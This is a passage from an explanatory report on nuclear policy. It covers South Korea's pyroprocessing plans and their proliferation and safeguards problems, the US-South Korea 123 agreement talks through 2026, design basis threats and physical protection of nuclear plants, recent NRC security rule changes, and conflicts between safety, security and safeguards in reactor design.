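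These figures are easier to check than an expert's rating of "medium", and they distinguish between two cores, which the Generation IV ratings failed to do for the example site. But none of the twelve attributes measures the chance that inspectors would detect an attempt. In 2025 the laboratories were still analysing the misuse cases, and they had not repeated the safety and layout studies for the modified reactor. Because of the change of fuel, the modified reactor also no longer demonstrates a way of burning transuranic elements from spent fuel, as the original was meant to do.

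## South Korean pyroprocessing and the claim of proliferation-resistant recycling

South Korea wants to burn the transuranic elements in its spent fuel in sodium-cooled fast reactors, which requires extracting them first. KAERI, the institute behind SMART100, favours *pyroprocessing*, an electrochemical form of reprocessing that never isolates plutonium. Supporters call it proliferation resistant for that reason.

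South Korea has 26 power reactors but neither enriches uranium nor reprocesses spent fuel, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Korea presses US for expanded nuclear fuel rights*. It has long asked the United States for permission to do both, usually at the same time. Enrichment would give it a domestic source of fresh fuel. Pyroprocessing treats spent fuel, so the arguments for it have no bearing on whether South Korea should enrich uranium.

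### From spent fuel to metal ingots

PUREX, the conventional reprocessing method used at Rokkasho, dissolves spent fuel in acid. In pyroprocessing, the operator converts the fuel from oxide to metal and places it in molten salt. An electric current then deposits most of the uranium on an electrode. A later step collects the plutonium together with neptunium, americium, curium and some of the remaining uranium. Most of the fission products stay in the salt or escape as gas, and the operator must treat them as waste.

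*Nuclear fuel reprocessing* (Woo, Chirayath and Fuhrmann, 2020) describes a process that produces an ingot of uranium and a mixed ingot containing equal amounts of uranium and transuranic elements. The mixed ingot would become fuel for a fast reactor, and the operator would reprocess that fuel after each use until nearly all the transuranics had split. Without fast reactors, a pyroprocessing plant would only turn spent fuel into ingots and several kinds of waste.

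The American physicist Frank von Hippel criticised the plan in detail in *South Korean Reprocessing* in 2010. KAERI had started research on reprocessing in the early 1970s, when South Korea briefly pursued nuclear weapons, and had worked on pyroprocessing since 1997. By 2010, about a tenth of its 1,100 employees were involved in this work, but they had not yet processed any irradiated fuel, which required American permission.

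### Full pools

The practical case for pyroprocessing begins with the limited space for storing spent fuel. In 2010 South Korea's nuclear utility, Korea Hydro and Nuclear Power, expected storage at its four sites to fill up between 2016 and 2021. Moving older fuel into dry casks beside the reactors is routine in the United States, but the utility expected local communities to resist it. By 2021 South Korea had accumulated more than 17,500 tons of spent fuel, and KED Global reported that pyroprocessing was expected to help the country make use of it.

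KAERI's timetable undermines this argument. It proposed a plant that could process 10 tons a year by 2016, when the country's pressurised water reactors would be discharging more than 400 tons a year. A prototype that could process 100 tons a year would follow in 2025, but the country would be producing about 800 tons of new spent fuel a year by 2030. Even if KAERI had met every date, most of the fuel would still have needed storage. The programme fell far behind schedule, yet the reactors are still running, so the utility evidently found more storage space.

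Pyroprocessing would also be an expensive way to free up space. Von Hippel cites a Japanese estimate that PUREX reprocessing adds $2,400 to the cost of managing each kilogram of spent fuel, and an American comparison in which pyroprocessing could cost considerably more than PUREX. Central dry storage costs about $100 per kilogram. For 400 tons of fuel, PUREX would add roughly $1 billion, while dry storage would cost about $40 million. The Korean utility refused to back KAERI's plan until it saw credible cost estimates.

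Supporters can reply that cheap storage is useless if no town will accept it. Japanese utilities make the same argument, and von Hippel thinks Rokkasho's main function is to give them somewhere to send spent fuel. But a pyroprocessing plant also needs a host town, which would have to accept fission products and surplus plutonium as well as incoming fuel. Aomori prefecture, which hosts Rokkasho, had received about $1.7 billion in incentive payments by 2004. A government willing to pay that much could instead offer the money to a town that agreed to store intact fuel.

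### Less waste, eventually

KAERI also argues that South Korea is too small to bury all the spent fuel it will produce this century, and that removing the transuranics would greatly shrink the repository. Von Hippel traced the claimed reduction to American studies of Yucca Mountain in Nevada. In those studies, the rock midway between the waste tunnels had to stay below the boiling point of water. The rock would be hottest about 2,000 years after burial, when long-lived transuranics would produce most of the heat, so the waste could be packed much more closely if they were removed.

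KAERI was considering a different kind of repository, with copper canisters surrounded by clay in wet granite. The clay next to the canisters must not dry out and crack, so the heat the fuel gives off when it is buried limits the repository's capacity. KAERI assumed the fuel would be buried 40 years after leaving the reactor. At that age, transuranics produce slightly less than half the heat, and removing all of them would roughly double the capacity.

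According to von Hippel, waiting until the fuel was 100 years old would have a similar effect. A rough calculation supports this. The fission products that produce most of the remaining heat have half-lives of about 30 years, so another 60 years would cut their heat to a quarter. That alone would reduce the total heat to about 60%, and some of the transuranics would decay too.

The waste benefit also depends on the fast reactors. Von Hippel estimated that burning the transuranics from 40 gigawatts of ordinary reactors would take 16 to 30 gigawatts of fast reactors, but KAERI proposed to build one 0.6-gigawatt demonstration reactor before 2050. That reactor would need 2 to 3 tons of plutonium to start, and would then consume 0.2 to 0.4 tons of transuranics a year. The prototype plant would separate about a ton a year, so even with the reactor running, the surplus of separated transuranics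 would grow by 600 to 800 kg a year, or roughly 75 to 100 significant quantities. South Korea would have to guard this stockpile and open it to inspectors.

### What the mixed product protects against

The claim about weapons rests on the composition of the mixed ingot. Aju News summarised the claim in 2021 by saying that the product is "thermally and radioactively far too hot to use for a weapon". This may well be true of the ingot itself, since nobody would choose such a mixture for a weapon if purer plutonium were available. But a state could also extract plutonium from the ingot, so its resistance to proliferation depends on how much extra work that would take.

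Pyroprocessing removes most of the obstacles that protect plutonium in spent fuel. The first stage drives off caesium-137, which accounts for most of the gamma radiation around fuel more than ten years old. Von Hippel estimates that the radiation around the resulting transuranic mixture is about 0.1% of the level around spent fuel, and less than 1% of the level at which the IAEA considers material self-protecting. A state could then extract the plutonium without the remote-controlled equipment and heavy shielding that spent fuel requires. The plutonium is also much more concentrated. About 800 kg of spent fuel contains 8 kg of plutonium, one significant quantity, whereas roughly 20 kg of the mixture would contain the same amount.

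Six American national laboratories and a consulting company examined the broader claim for the US government. *Proliferation Risk Reduction Study of Alternative Spent Fuel Processing* (Bari, Cheng and colleagues, 2009) compared PUREX with pyroprocessing, COEX and the UREX+ family, most of which leave plutonium mixed with other elements. The study used the Generation IV method to assess both theft and proliferation by a non-nuclear-weapon state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol.

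They sorted the processes by product:

| Plutonium leaves the plant with | Processes | Advantage over PUREX against a state | Advantage against thieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium, neptunium, americium and curium | Pyroprocessing, one form of UREX+ | small | some |
| Neptunium, americium and curium | Two forms of UREX+ | small | some |
| Uranium, sometimes with neptunium | COEX, three forms of UREX+ | small | some |
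| Neptunium only | Three forms of UREX+ | essentially none | essentially none |

The advantage against a state is small because a state could easily purify the products or change the process to make pure plutonium. Bari and colleagues thought inspectors might readily detect such an attempt while they still had access. But after a breakout, a state that had prepared could convert the plant in a few days to a few weeks. The IAEA and the UN Security Council might need at least that long to agree on a response.

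They found "minimal additional proliferation resistance" if a state already had PUREX or could design and run a reprocessing plant of similar complexity. Any country that had built and operated its own pyroprocessing plant would meet that condition.

Thieves would have more trouble, because they would need extra time, money and skill to purify the mixture. But its radiation would probably not stop someone willing to be injured, and all the products would need the strictest category of physical protection. Bari and colleagues based these conclusions mostly on expert judgement, and the conversion times are estimates. Still, two of the laboratories involved, Argonne and Idaho, had developed pyroprocessing and so had good reason to present it favourably.

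South Korea has no PUREX plant to replace, so comparing pyroprocessing with PUREX also makes it look more proliferation resistant than it should. The country's alternative is to leave the plutonium in spent fuel. Von Hippel concluded that pyroprocessing is slightly more proliferation resistant than PUREX but much less so than not reprocessing. Matzkin-Bridger, of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, writes that every form of reprocessing, including pyroprocessing, produces material usable in weapons.

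Some officials in the George W. Bush administration and at KAERI tried to avoid this comparison by arguing that pyroprocessing was not reprocessing. The 2009 comparison treats it as reprocessing, which is sensible because the plant takes in spent fuel and separates the plutonium from most of the fission products.

### Accounting without a tank

Pyroprocessing's main advantage against proliferation by a state depends on inspectors noticing any change in the process, but a pyroprocessing plant is harder to inspect than a conventional reprocessing plant. It has no input tank like Rokkasho's, so inspectors would start from the reactor operator's calculations, which would have the 3–10% uncertainty that Boyer gave for the example sodium site. Sampling the solid fuel would not help much, because burn-up varies along each rod and between rods.

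The table applies that range, with a 1% error for comparison, to the plants KAERI proposed and to a plant large enough for all the fuel expected in 2030. It assumes that transuranics make up about 1% of the fuel and that the error is in the same direction all year.

| Plant | Spent fuel a year | Transuranics a year | Error at 1% | Error at 3–10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering-scale plant | 10 t | 100 kg | 1 kg | 3–10 kg |
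| Prototype | 100 t | 1 t | 10 kg | 30–100 kg |
| Plant for all the fuel expected in 2030 | 800 t | 8 t | 80 kg | 240–800 kg |

Inspectors could probably cope with the smallest plant, where the error is around one significant quantity at worst. The error could exceed twelve significant quantities at the prototype and a hundred at the largest plant. A successful trial of safeguards at a small plant would therefore be weak evidence that they would work at a plant big enough to solve the storage problem.

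The rest of the material balance is difficult too. Plutonium builds up in the salt before the operator collects it, so a stocktaking has to include the salt, and samples from different parts of the salt may not match. Metal can also separate unevenly as it solidifies, so a small piece of an ingot may not represent the whole. More material stays on electrodes, containers and scraps of cladding. Operators of a plant that dissolves fuel in acid can rinse out much of this residue, but in pyroprocessing the salt and metal solidify on the equipment.

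The curium neutron counter that Rokkasho uses for waste is one candidate instrument. It suits pyroprocessing fairly well because curium and plutonium should end up in the same ingot, but it still requires measuring the ratio between them in a representative sample. Bari and colleagues wrote that several of the alternative processes create measurement problems that PUREX does not have, and that some would need considerable work on new safeguards approaches. They called for better instruments but gave no accuracy figures for any.

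A designer could make up for some of this. Pyroprocessing has to take place in heavily shielded rooms, which can be built with few exits, and detectors at those exits could check every container. The designer could also leave no spare shielded space where a state could install extra separation equipment. After a breakout, though, the detectors would no longer matter and the state could start rebuilding.

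### American consent and the joint study

The United States has a say in South Korean pyroprocessing because it supplied fuel and technology for the country's nuclear programme. American law requires a cooperation agreement, called a *123 agreement* after Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act, for such trade. The 1974 agreement required American consent before South Korea altered irradiated American fuel "in form or content". South Korea also asked for consent as a matter of policy when the fuel came from elsewhere.

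In 1992 North and South Korea jointly promised not to possess reprocessing or enrichment plants. North Korea has broken that promise repeatedly, and South Korean supporters of pyroprocessing see little reason to remain bound by it. American officials worried that if the South also abandoned the promise, they would lose a basis for any future disarmament talks with the North.

Negotiations on a new agreement began in October 2010. According to Orta (2026), in *Rethinking the U.S.-South Korea 123 Agreement in a New Strategic Era*, South Korea wanted advance consent for both enrichment and reprocessing, and complained that Japan already had long-term consent to reprocess. The complaint is fair, but Japan is also a discouraging example, since it had accumulated almost 50 tons of separated plutonium by 2010 while waiting for fast reactors that never became commercial. The American negotiator,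 Robert Einhorn, described the answer to South Korea as "not now" rather than "no, never".

To postpone the decision on reprocessing, the two governments agreed to a ten-year Joint Fuel Cycle Study, which began in 2011. It was supposed to consider a wide range of ways to manage spent fuel, but South Korea would support work only on pyroprocessing, according to the Arms Control Association. They planned a test at Idaho National Laboratory that would use fuel from a commercial reactor and follow the Korean process as closely as possible. The test was meant to assess the process's technical performance and cost, and how well inspectors could safeguard it.

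The new cooperation agreement took effect in November 2015 and runs until 2035, with a possible five-year extension. It set up a high-level commission to consider enrichment and reprocessing, but didn't give advance consent for either. The commission could approve enrichment up to 20% uranium-235 (Davenport, 2025, *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing*). For spent fuel, it was to take the results of the joint study into account.

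The study's steering committee approved its final report in 2021. Kim's *Official Approval of Korea-US Joint Research Report on Spent Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing* quotes the science ministry as denying that the programme had entered a demonstration or commercial stage. In September 2021, the ministry set up a nine-member committee to decide whether research should continue, but it did not publish the joint study's results, as Asia Economy's *10 Years of Research and Reexamination* notes. The main finding made public was a recommendation for further research towards commercial use.

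Ten years of joint work should have produced the best available evidence on costs, waste and measurement accuracy. The ministry withheld the findings in 2021, so outsiders could not tell whether the results answered von Hippel's objections or the 2009 study, and the researchers' recommendation to continue the work can't settle that question.

### The promise of 2025 and the talks of 2026

President Trump and President Lee Jae Myung met in South Korea in October 2025. In the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025), published on 13 November, the United States said it "supports the process that will lead to" civil uranium enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, subject to American law and consistent with the existing 123 agreement. This was a major political change, because Washington had previously refused such requests. But the United States did not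 consent to either activity, and the fact sheet did not mention pyroprocessing.

In the fact sheet, the United States also approved South Korean nuclear-powered submarines. South Korea's navy wants fuel enriched to less than 20%, which the country hopes to buy from the United States. The 123 agreement forbids any military use of material supplied under it, so South Korea is seeking a separate agreement for submarine fuel.

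Wi Sung-lac, Lee's national security adviser, said that enrichment and reprocessing had purely economic purposes and were unrelated to any potential for nuclear weapons, according to Financial News' *Wi Sung-lac* (2025). Lee is not calling for nuclear weapons, but South Koreans continue to debate whether the country needs them, and a previous president, Yoon Suk Yeol, had suggested that it might. The economic argument is easier to accept for enrichment, which could supply fuel for South Korean reactors at home and abroad, than for reprocessing, where cost estimates weaken it. In December 2025 Lee disclosed that he and Trump had discussed a uranium enrichment project owned equally by the two countries, but the idea did not include reprocessing.

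Formal talks opened in Seoul on 2 and 3 June 2026. *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines* (Park, 2026) lists three legal routes under discussion: fully revising the 123 agreement, partially amending it, or writing new rules for carrying it out. The American delegation called the first meeting a success, but progress soon slowed.

In July the United States signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia that could allow enrichment there after a two-year joint study, though Trump added a political condition the next day. Ellen Kim (2026), in *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case*, expects the deal to show how Congress might react to South Korean enrichment. The deal would be a much weaker precedent for reprocessing.

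In September, pyroprocessing came up in separate talks about South Korean investment in the United States. *Korea-US $200 bil. investment talks hit last-stage hurdles over 'commercial viability'* (Lee, 2026) describes a reported American proposal that South Korea invest in plants to process spent fuel from American reactors. The investment could give Korean companies experience with the technology, but it would not empty any spent-fuel pools in Korea or permit South Korea to reprocess at home. It would also make it harder for Washington to argue that other countries should avoid the technology.

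On 29 October an American official said that enrichment and reprocessing would both need further discussions under 123 agreements (Park, 2026, *US official calls Korean firms' participation in nuclear expansion 'almost mandatory'*). A few days later, the newspaper Segye Ilbo reported little progress on either, or on submarines, and revealed that South Korea's nuclear export association had hired an American lobbying firm in June (김, 2026, *韓·美 원자력 협력 교착에… KNA, 美 로비업체와 계약*).

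The Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections. *높아진 '핵잠수함, 농축·재처리 허들' 어떻게 넘어야 하나* (유, 2026) reports that Korean observers expect this to make it harder to get permission for enrichment and reprocessing. *여야, 핵잠 열쇠 쥔 美민주당 설득 나선다* (송, 2026) reports that by 18 November the talks on submarine fuel had also stalled, and that South Korean lawmakers from both main parties were planning to visit the United States after their parliamentary session ends in December to seek the support of Democratic leaders. South Korea may need that support if Congress has to review a submarine fuel agreement.

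## The design basis threat and the early layout of a facility

A South Korean pyroprocessing plant would need guards as well as inspectors, because thieves might want its ingots too. Engineers cannot decide how thick to make a wall or where to station the guards until they know who might attack. The *design basis threat* describes the adversary that the plant's protection must be able to defeat, including its numbers, skills, weapons and inside help. The host state writes this description, although in safeguards the state is itself the suspect.

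### Who writes the threat and what it contains

According to the IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021), the state puts one authority in charge of the design basis threat. Intelligence agencies, the police and the armed forces supply information about real groups and past attacks, and operators can comment on what a proposed requirement would cost them. The authority screens out adversaries who lack the means or the motive to cause serious harm. It sorts the rest into types, adjusts their assumed capabilities for policy reasons, and tailors the result to particular plants.

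The guide includes a template in which the authority fills in how many attackers to expect, what weapons, explosives and tools they carry, and whether they would come by road, rail, air, water or underground. The authority also states whether the attackers are willing to kill or die, and whether an insider would help them actively or passively. A longer list in the guide adds the attackers' knowledge of the site and their skill in attacking computers.

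The authority should not leave out an adversary just because a plant's existing defences would stop it, since the operator could then remove those defences as unnecessary. It also should not combine the worst features of every known group, unless those features could realistically occur together.

For policy reasons, a state may assume a stronger adversary than its intelligence supports, to allow for gaps in what it knows, or a weaker one, after comparing the cost of protection with the benefit. The design basis threat is therefore partly a decision about how much security to pay for.

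The design basis threat also divides responsibility between the operator and the state. The operator must be able to defeat any adversary up to the defined level, and the state is mainly responsible for anything stronger, although the operator may still have to help. For example, a utility is not expected to shoot down an airliner. *Alternative Physical Security Requirements for Advanced Reactors* (2024), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes the NRC's version as an adversary that a plant's owner "can reasonably be expected to defend against".

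States keep the details secret because an attacker who knew that a plant was built to stop six people could bring ten. But the secrecy makes early design harder. Each state defines its own threat, so a company that sells one reactor in several countries may have to design against several threats, and it may not see some of the details until late in the process. Even within the United States, current rules let companies store and process sensitive security information only on standalone computers. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule, acknowledges that this significantly burdens reactor companies trying to build security into their designs, and would let them view the information over a network.

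A regulator can use its description of the threat in two ways. Under a *performance-based* approach, it gives the description to the operator, who works out possible attacks and designs a system to defeat them. Under a *prescriptive* approach, the regulator keeps the description to itself and lists the fences, searches and guards it requires. The performance-based approach gives designers more freedom, but both the regulator and the operator need more expertise to use it well. The IAEA recommends that states consider a design basis threat for the most sensitive nuclear material and for plants where sabotage could have severe radiological consequences.

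### Finding the equipment to protect

*Security by design* means planning physical protection from the first sketches. According to the IAEA's *Safety, Security and Safeguards from a Regulatory Perspective* (2023), designers traditionally left it until late, partly because the final security equipment is among the last things installed in a plant. The NRC says the initial designs of the existing American reactors did not account for security.

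The work begins with the safety analysis, which already shows what equipment keeps the fuel cool and the radioactivity contained. Security analysts use it to find *target sets*, the combinations of equipment that a saboteur would have to disable to cause a release. For example, if either of two pumps can cool the core, a saboteur would have to disable both. But if the pumps share a power supply, disabling that supply might be enough. In the 2023 report, a forum of small-reactor regulators recommends using the probability models from safety studies to identify the *vital areas* that contain such equipment.

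The designer can then put the vital equipment in a few rooms behind heavy walls, so that guards have less to defend. However, if both pumps are in the same room, an intruder who gets in can wreck both. If they are in separate rooms with separate entrances, attackers have to break in twice. This is a particular concern for compact small reactors. The forum notes that a compact layout may help the guards respond, but may also leave fewer barriers between an intruder and a vital area.

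Putting a reactor underground removes some of the routes an attacker could use to reach it. Passive cooling, which relies on natural forces such as gravity, removes some of the pumps and power supplies that a saboteur could attack. The forum's regulators want companies to justify any claimed security benefit in the security assessment. They are right to, because a system that can tolerate a failed pump may still depend on a tank or valve that a saboteur could break.

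These choices can reduce the number of guards a facility needs. One company that NNSA helped needs fewer full-time security staff as a result, although NNSA has not shown how much of this reduction comes from the layout.

### Detection, delay and response

As in the Generation IV method, barriers count only if the attackers reach them after an alarm has sounded. Security engineers summarise a system's effectiveness in a textbook formula:

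P(effective) = P(interruption) × P(neutralisation)

*Interruption* means that enough guards arrive in time to confront the attackers, and *neutralisation* means that the guards then stop them. To estimate interruption, analysts need the attackers' likely routes, the time needed to cross each barrier, and the chance of detection at each point. According to the IAEA guide, operators should include all three in their attack scenarios.

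The table compares two invented layouts for the same plant. In the first, the designer designed the structure itself to delay attackers. In the second, the owner found out later that the doors were too weak, and put more guards closer to the building. Both layouts have sensors at the fence, the outer door and the inner door. Each sensor has an independent 80% chance of detecting the attackers as they reach it.

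| | Delay built into the structure | Guards added later |
|---|---|---|
| Time to cross the yard | 2 min | 2 min |
| Time to get through the outer door | 3 min | 1 min |
| Time to get through the inner door | 6 min | 1 min |
| Time to disable the equipment | 1 min | 1 min |
| Total time after reaching the fence | 12 min | 5 min |
| Guards on duty | 5 | 10 |
| Time for guards to arrive after an alarm | 6 min | 4 min |
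| Sensors that give enough warning | all three | fence only |
| P(interruption) | 99% | 80% |
| P(neutralisation) | 80% | 90% |
| P(effective) | 79% | 72% |

In the second layout, an alarm at the outer door comes too late, because the attackers need only three more minutes and the guards need four. Even if the guards won every fight, overall effectiveness could not exceed 80%. A second independent sensor at the fence would raise the chance of interruption to 96% and overall effectiveness to 86%, which is better than the first layout.

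Adding equipment later can therefore work, but it leaves little margin for delay and requires a large payroll. If the guards took two minutes longer to respond, the first layout would still be 77% effective, while the second layout's effectiveness would drop to zero. Keeping five extra guards on duty around the clock also takes at least 21 full-time employees for as long as the plant runs.

The formula makes the estimate of protection look more exact than it is. If an insider disables the alarm system, all three sensors fail together. The chance of neutralisation is also hard to estimate without realistic exercises, which have become part of the American dispute over small reactors.

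### American rules for advanced reactors

The NRC's existing rule for power reactors requires at least ten armed responders on duty around the clock, which takes at least 42 full-time employees. A 50-megawatt reactor would need twenty times as many responders per megawatt as a 1,000-megawatt reactor, so the rule could make the smallest plants uneconomic. The rule also requires owners to prevent significant damage to the core and sabotage of spent fuel, even if little radiation would reach the public.

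In 2016 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobbying group, proposed judging advanced reactors by the consequences of an attack instead. The NRC accepted part of the argument. Many advanced reactors would contain less radioactive material than a large reactor, and some would release it more slowly. The NRC began work on a limited rule in 2018, although members of the public and a non-governmental organisation opposed the idea. One of its security staff formally objected to the draft in 2022, but the NRC made no changes in response and published the proposal in 2024.

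A broader rule for advanced reactors came out in March 2026. Its security provisions require an owner who chooses this route to keep the radiation dose from any release below a set limit (*Security Requirements at Commercial Nuclear Plants*, 2026, in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations). The limit in the NRC's older siting rules is 25 rem (250 millisieverts) over two hours for a person at the site's boundary.

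The owner must look for *achievable* target sets, meaning those that the design basis adversary could destroy and that would lead irreversibly to a dose above the limit. What the owner has to do next depends on the result:

- If there are none, and the owner has not counted on guards, alarms or operators to reach that result, the plant is exempt from the rest of the section.
- If there are none, but only because guards, alarms or operators would act, the owner must make sure that they will.
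- If there are some, the owner needs a full protection programme.

Owners may rely on the local police or other outside forces for armed response if the plant can delay attackers until those forces arrive. In the invented example, if the police needed 30 minutes to arrive, even the stronger building's 12-minute delay would be too short. Owners must also offer the police training and plan for times when the police are unavailable.

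In June 2026 the NRC proposed extending much of this to other reactors, including existing ones. The proposal would abolish the minimum of ten responders and let owners rely on the police, though they would need the NRC's prior approval to rely on outside forces alone. It would cut required tactical drills from four a year to two. Each guard would take part in a full mock attack every three years instead of every year, although each plant would still hold at least one a year.

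The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, says the old rules reflect "the threats and technologies of the past", according to Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026). The NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. This total includes savings on drug testing and spent fuel stores, and is equivalent to roughly half a million dollars a year for each operating US reactor.

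### The objections

The main critic, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, objects in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026) that terrorists could cause a meltdown as severe as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 without the NRC counting it as radiological sabotage. He seems right, because although about half the core melted in that accident, the highest estimated dose to anyone off the site was below 1 millisievert, far under the limit.

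The NRC replies that existing reactors would meet the new standard by continuing to prevent core damage. But their owners could choose the new method, accept the possibility of a meltdown and rely on the containment building, which held in the Three Mile Island accident. They would then have to show that attackers could not also breach the containment. The dose standard is easier to defend for a small reactor that has little to release than for a large one that depends on its containment.

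The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) quotes Lyman's objection to relying on the police, who may be busy elsewhere and lack the training and equipment to fight terrorists. Delaying attackers for long enough could make up for the police arriving late, but not for their lack of skill. The March rule requires owners only to make periodic training available to the police, and exempts them from the training and qualification rules that apply to a plant's own guards.

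Realistic exercises could show whether the police or a smaller guard force would cope with an attack. According to Lyman, the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 US nuclear plants with mock attacks by 1998, and guards at 27 of them failed to stop the attackers, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand. Congress made NRC-run exercises compulsory in 2005. Performance has improved a lot since then, but 5 to 10% of plants still fail the exercises each year.

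In April 2026 the commissioners voted that the NRC should stop leading these exercises by 2028. Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reports that plant owners will lead them while the NRC observes. Lyman calls the change legally dubious because of the 2005 law, and says the NRC's staff had not offered it as an option. Letting owners lead the exercises may be the most damaging of the changes, because replacing detailed rules with performance standards makes sense only if somebody independent measures the performance, and an owner has an interest in an exercise its guards can win.

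The June proposal does not appear to be final yet. In late October 2026 the NRC completed a different rule, which lets companies support licence applications with evidence from government demonstration reactors. *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK’d* (gHale, 2026) describes it as the first major change to the reactor rules under President Trump's executive order. The NRC says it will still evaluate the safety of commercial projects independently. But the Energy Department secretly rewrote its safety and security directives for experimental reactors in 2025, cutting hundreds of pages of requirements, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* (2026). A demonstration reactor built under those directives may therefore provide little evidence about security.

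### When the threat changes

The IAEA suggests reviewing the design basis threat every 12 to 18 months. A plant that runs for 60 years would still have most of its original walls after at least 40 reviews. The guide warns that a system designed only for currently known threats might not be effective against future ones.

The attacks of September 2001 are the clearest example. Lyman writes that before them, security planners worried mostly about vehicle bombs and ground assaults. The NRC later increased the number of attackers that guards had to be able to defeat, and owners had to make costly changes to finished plants. The NRC's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009) gave existing plants until 31 March 2010 to comply with the revised rules. This was more than eight years after the attacks, although the NRC had issued security orders in the meantime.

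The NRC did not require guards to defend against aircraft. Since 2009 it has required designers of new reactors to assess the impact of a large airliner and include features that limit the damage. This is a good example of security by design, because a stronger building protects the reactor without the operator having to shoot down aircraft. It also shows how awkward the division of responsibility can be. Al Qaeda considered attacking a nuclear plant near New York but decided against it, partly because it believed, wrongly according to Lyman, that the airspace was protected.

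Some requirements went unrevised for much longer, such as the NRC's rules for fuel of intermediate sensitivity, which date from 1979. After 2001, the NRC ordered extra protection at plants holding either more or less sensitive material, but it wrote no new general rules for intermediate material, which only non-power reactors held at the time. Many small reactors would use such fuel, enriched to just under 20%. The June 2026 proposal would strengthen protection of this fuel against theft, a change that even the Union of Concerned Scientists welcomes.

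Drones are a problem for any layout based on doors and fences. In the invented example, a drone could fly over all the barriers that gave the guards their 12 minutes. The IAEA guide now tells states to consider drones and other remotely operated weapons, but Lyman says the NRC has never required defences against them. A thick roof would help even against a drone that nobody had foreseen, while extra guards at the gate would make little difference.

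Cyberattack mainly threatens detection. The IAEA published its first guide to design basis threats in 2009, and one of its reference documents, from 1999, did not address computer security. The 2021 version says a cyberattack alone is very unlikely to be enough to steal nuclear material, but that one could disable alarms or falsify access passes before an armed intrusion. If a cyberattack disabled all the sensors in either invented layout, the chance of interruption would be zero, however strong the doors were. The March 2026 rule requires owners to consider cyberattacks when they identify target sets, but software will change many times during a reactor's life.

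The IAEA says a state may choose to design a new plant against a stronger adversary than its current assessment describes, because upgrading an operating plant can be expensive. Designers can also leave room for more barriers and sensors. Thick walls help against many kinds of attacker, and guards can learn new tactics, so a plant with both should adapt better than a plant with only one.

The exemption in the March 2026 rule is riskier in this respect. It applies only if the design basis adversary could not destroy any target set, so a stronger adversary or a new weapon could invalidate it. An exempt plant might have no armed guards of its own, and would not have to carry out the regular security reviews and performance tests in that section of the rules. The NRC could order improvements, as it did after 2001, but the owner would have to recruit and train a guard force for a building with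 no space set aside for one.

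## Where safety, security and safeguards requirements conflict or help one another

The thick walls and locked doors that slow attackers can also slow workers escaping a fire or keep inspectors away from the fuel. IAEA rules therefore require designers to consider safety, security and safeguards together.

The most basic rule covers safety and security but not safeguards. The IAEA's fundamental safety principles, reprinted in *Regulatory Oversight of the Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2024), require designers to integrate safety and security so that neither compromises the other. *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, which contains the IAEA's detailed design requirements, extends this rule to the state's system for accounting for nuclear material. That wording refers to the host state's own accounts, not to the inspectors' cameras and seals, although the IAEA's guide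 for reactor designers applies it to safeguards in general.

Guidance on how to do this is also uneven. The IAEA's safety advisers published a report on safety and security in 2010, and western European regulators covered the same two subjects in WENRA's *Interfaces between Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Security* (2019). Nguyen and colleagues consider the overlap between safety and safeguards less developed. The IAEA plans to rewrite its design requirements to include floating plants and reactors that are not cooled by water. According to its *Document Preparation Profile (DPP)* (2026), the new version will cover how safety interacts with security and with safeguards from the early stages of design. The plan does not mention conflicts between security and safeguards, such as guards keeping inspectors out.

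### What three separate reviews can miss

*System Studies for Global Nuclear Assurance & Security* (Williams, Osborn and Cohn, 2018) compared separate and combined analysis of safety, security and safeguards for a hypothetical plant with two small reactors. Four large water tanks around the containment supplied passive cooling, and any two of the four cooling systems were enough to protect the core.

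The safety analysis simulated a total loss of electrical power. If the passive cooling worked, no radioactivity escaped. If it failed, the first release came after about 20 hours. The security analysis tested four kinds of attack against three levels of protection, and counted an attack as successful if the attackers reached a control room. Forces from outside the site could respond in time in only two of the twelve cases. In the safeguards analysis, diversion was most likely to succeed from the spent fuel pond.

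The safety results undermined an assumption in the security analysis. Attackers who seize the control room do not necessarily damage the core, because the water keeps cooling it. Attacking the cooling systems would be more effective, but any two of them can cool the core, so attackers would have to disable three. A security team working alone might therefore put most of its guards around the control room and too few around the tanks. Nguyen and colleagues similarly say that passive systems can serve both safety and security "if designed for both functions".

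In their combined analysis, Williams and colleagues found five ways in which safety, security and safeguards affected each other, but only the need to protect the passive cooling seriously challenged the usual claims about small reactors. They called their results preliminary and mostly qualitative, and they didn't redesign the plant to see what integration would save. The main benefit came from giving the security analysts the safety results, which a designer could do without merging the two reviews.

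### Five design choices

The SMR Regulators' Forum, a group of national regulators formed in 2014, examined these overlaps more systematically. Its 2023 report, published by the IAEA, contains 28 "common positions" for designers and regulators. They make a useful checklist, but many are very general, and in four the regulators add that possible synergies "should also be explored". The table sets out five of the main conflicts.

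| Design choice | Safety | Security | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency exits | Several short routes that anyone can open from inside | Few doors, all slow to break through | Few openings that material could pass through, all monitored |
| Cables through the containment | Few holes, all leak-tight | No gap or cable that an intruder could exploit | Power and data links for cameras and detectors |
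| Entry to sensitive rooms | Quick entry for operators and emergency crews | Entry for as few people as possible | Entry for inspectors, sometimes at short notice |
| Data leaving the plant | No outside interference with the controls | No way in for hackers and no leak of sensitive details | Prompt data that the operator can't alter |
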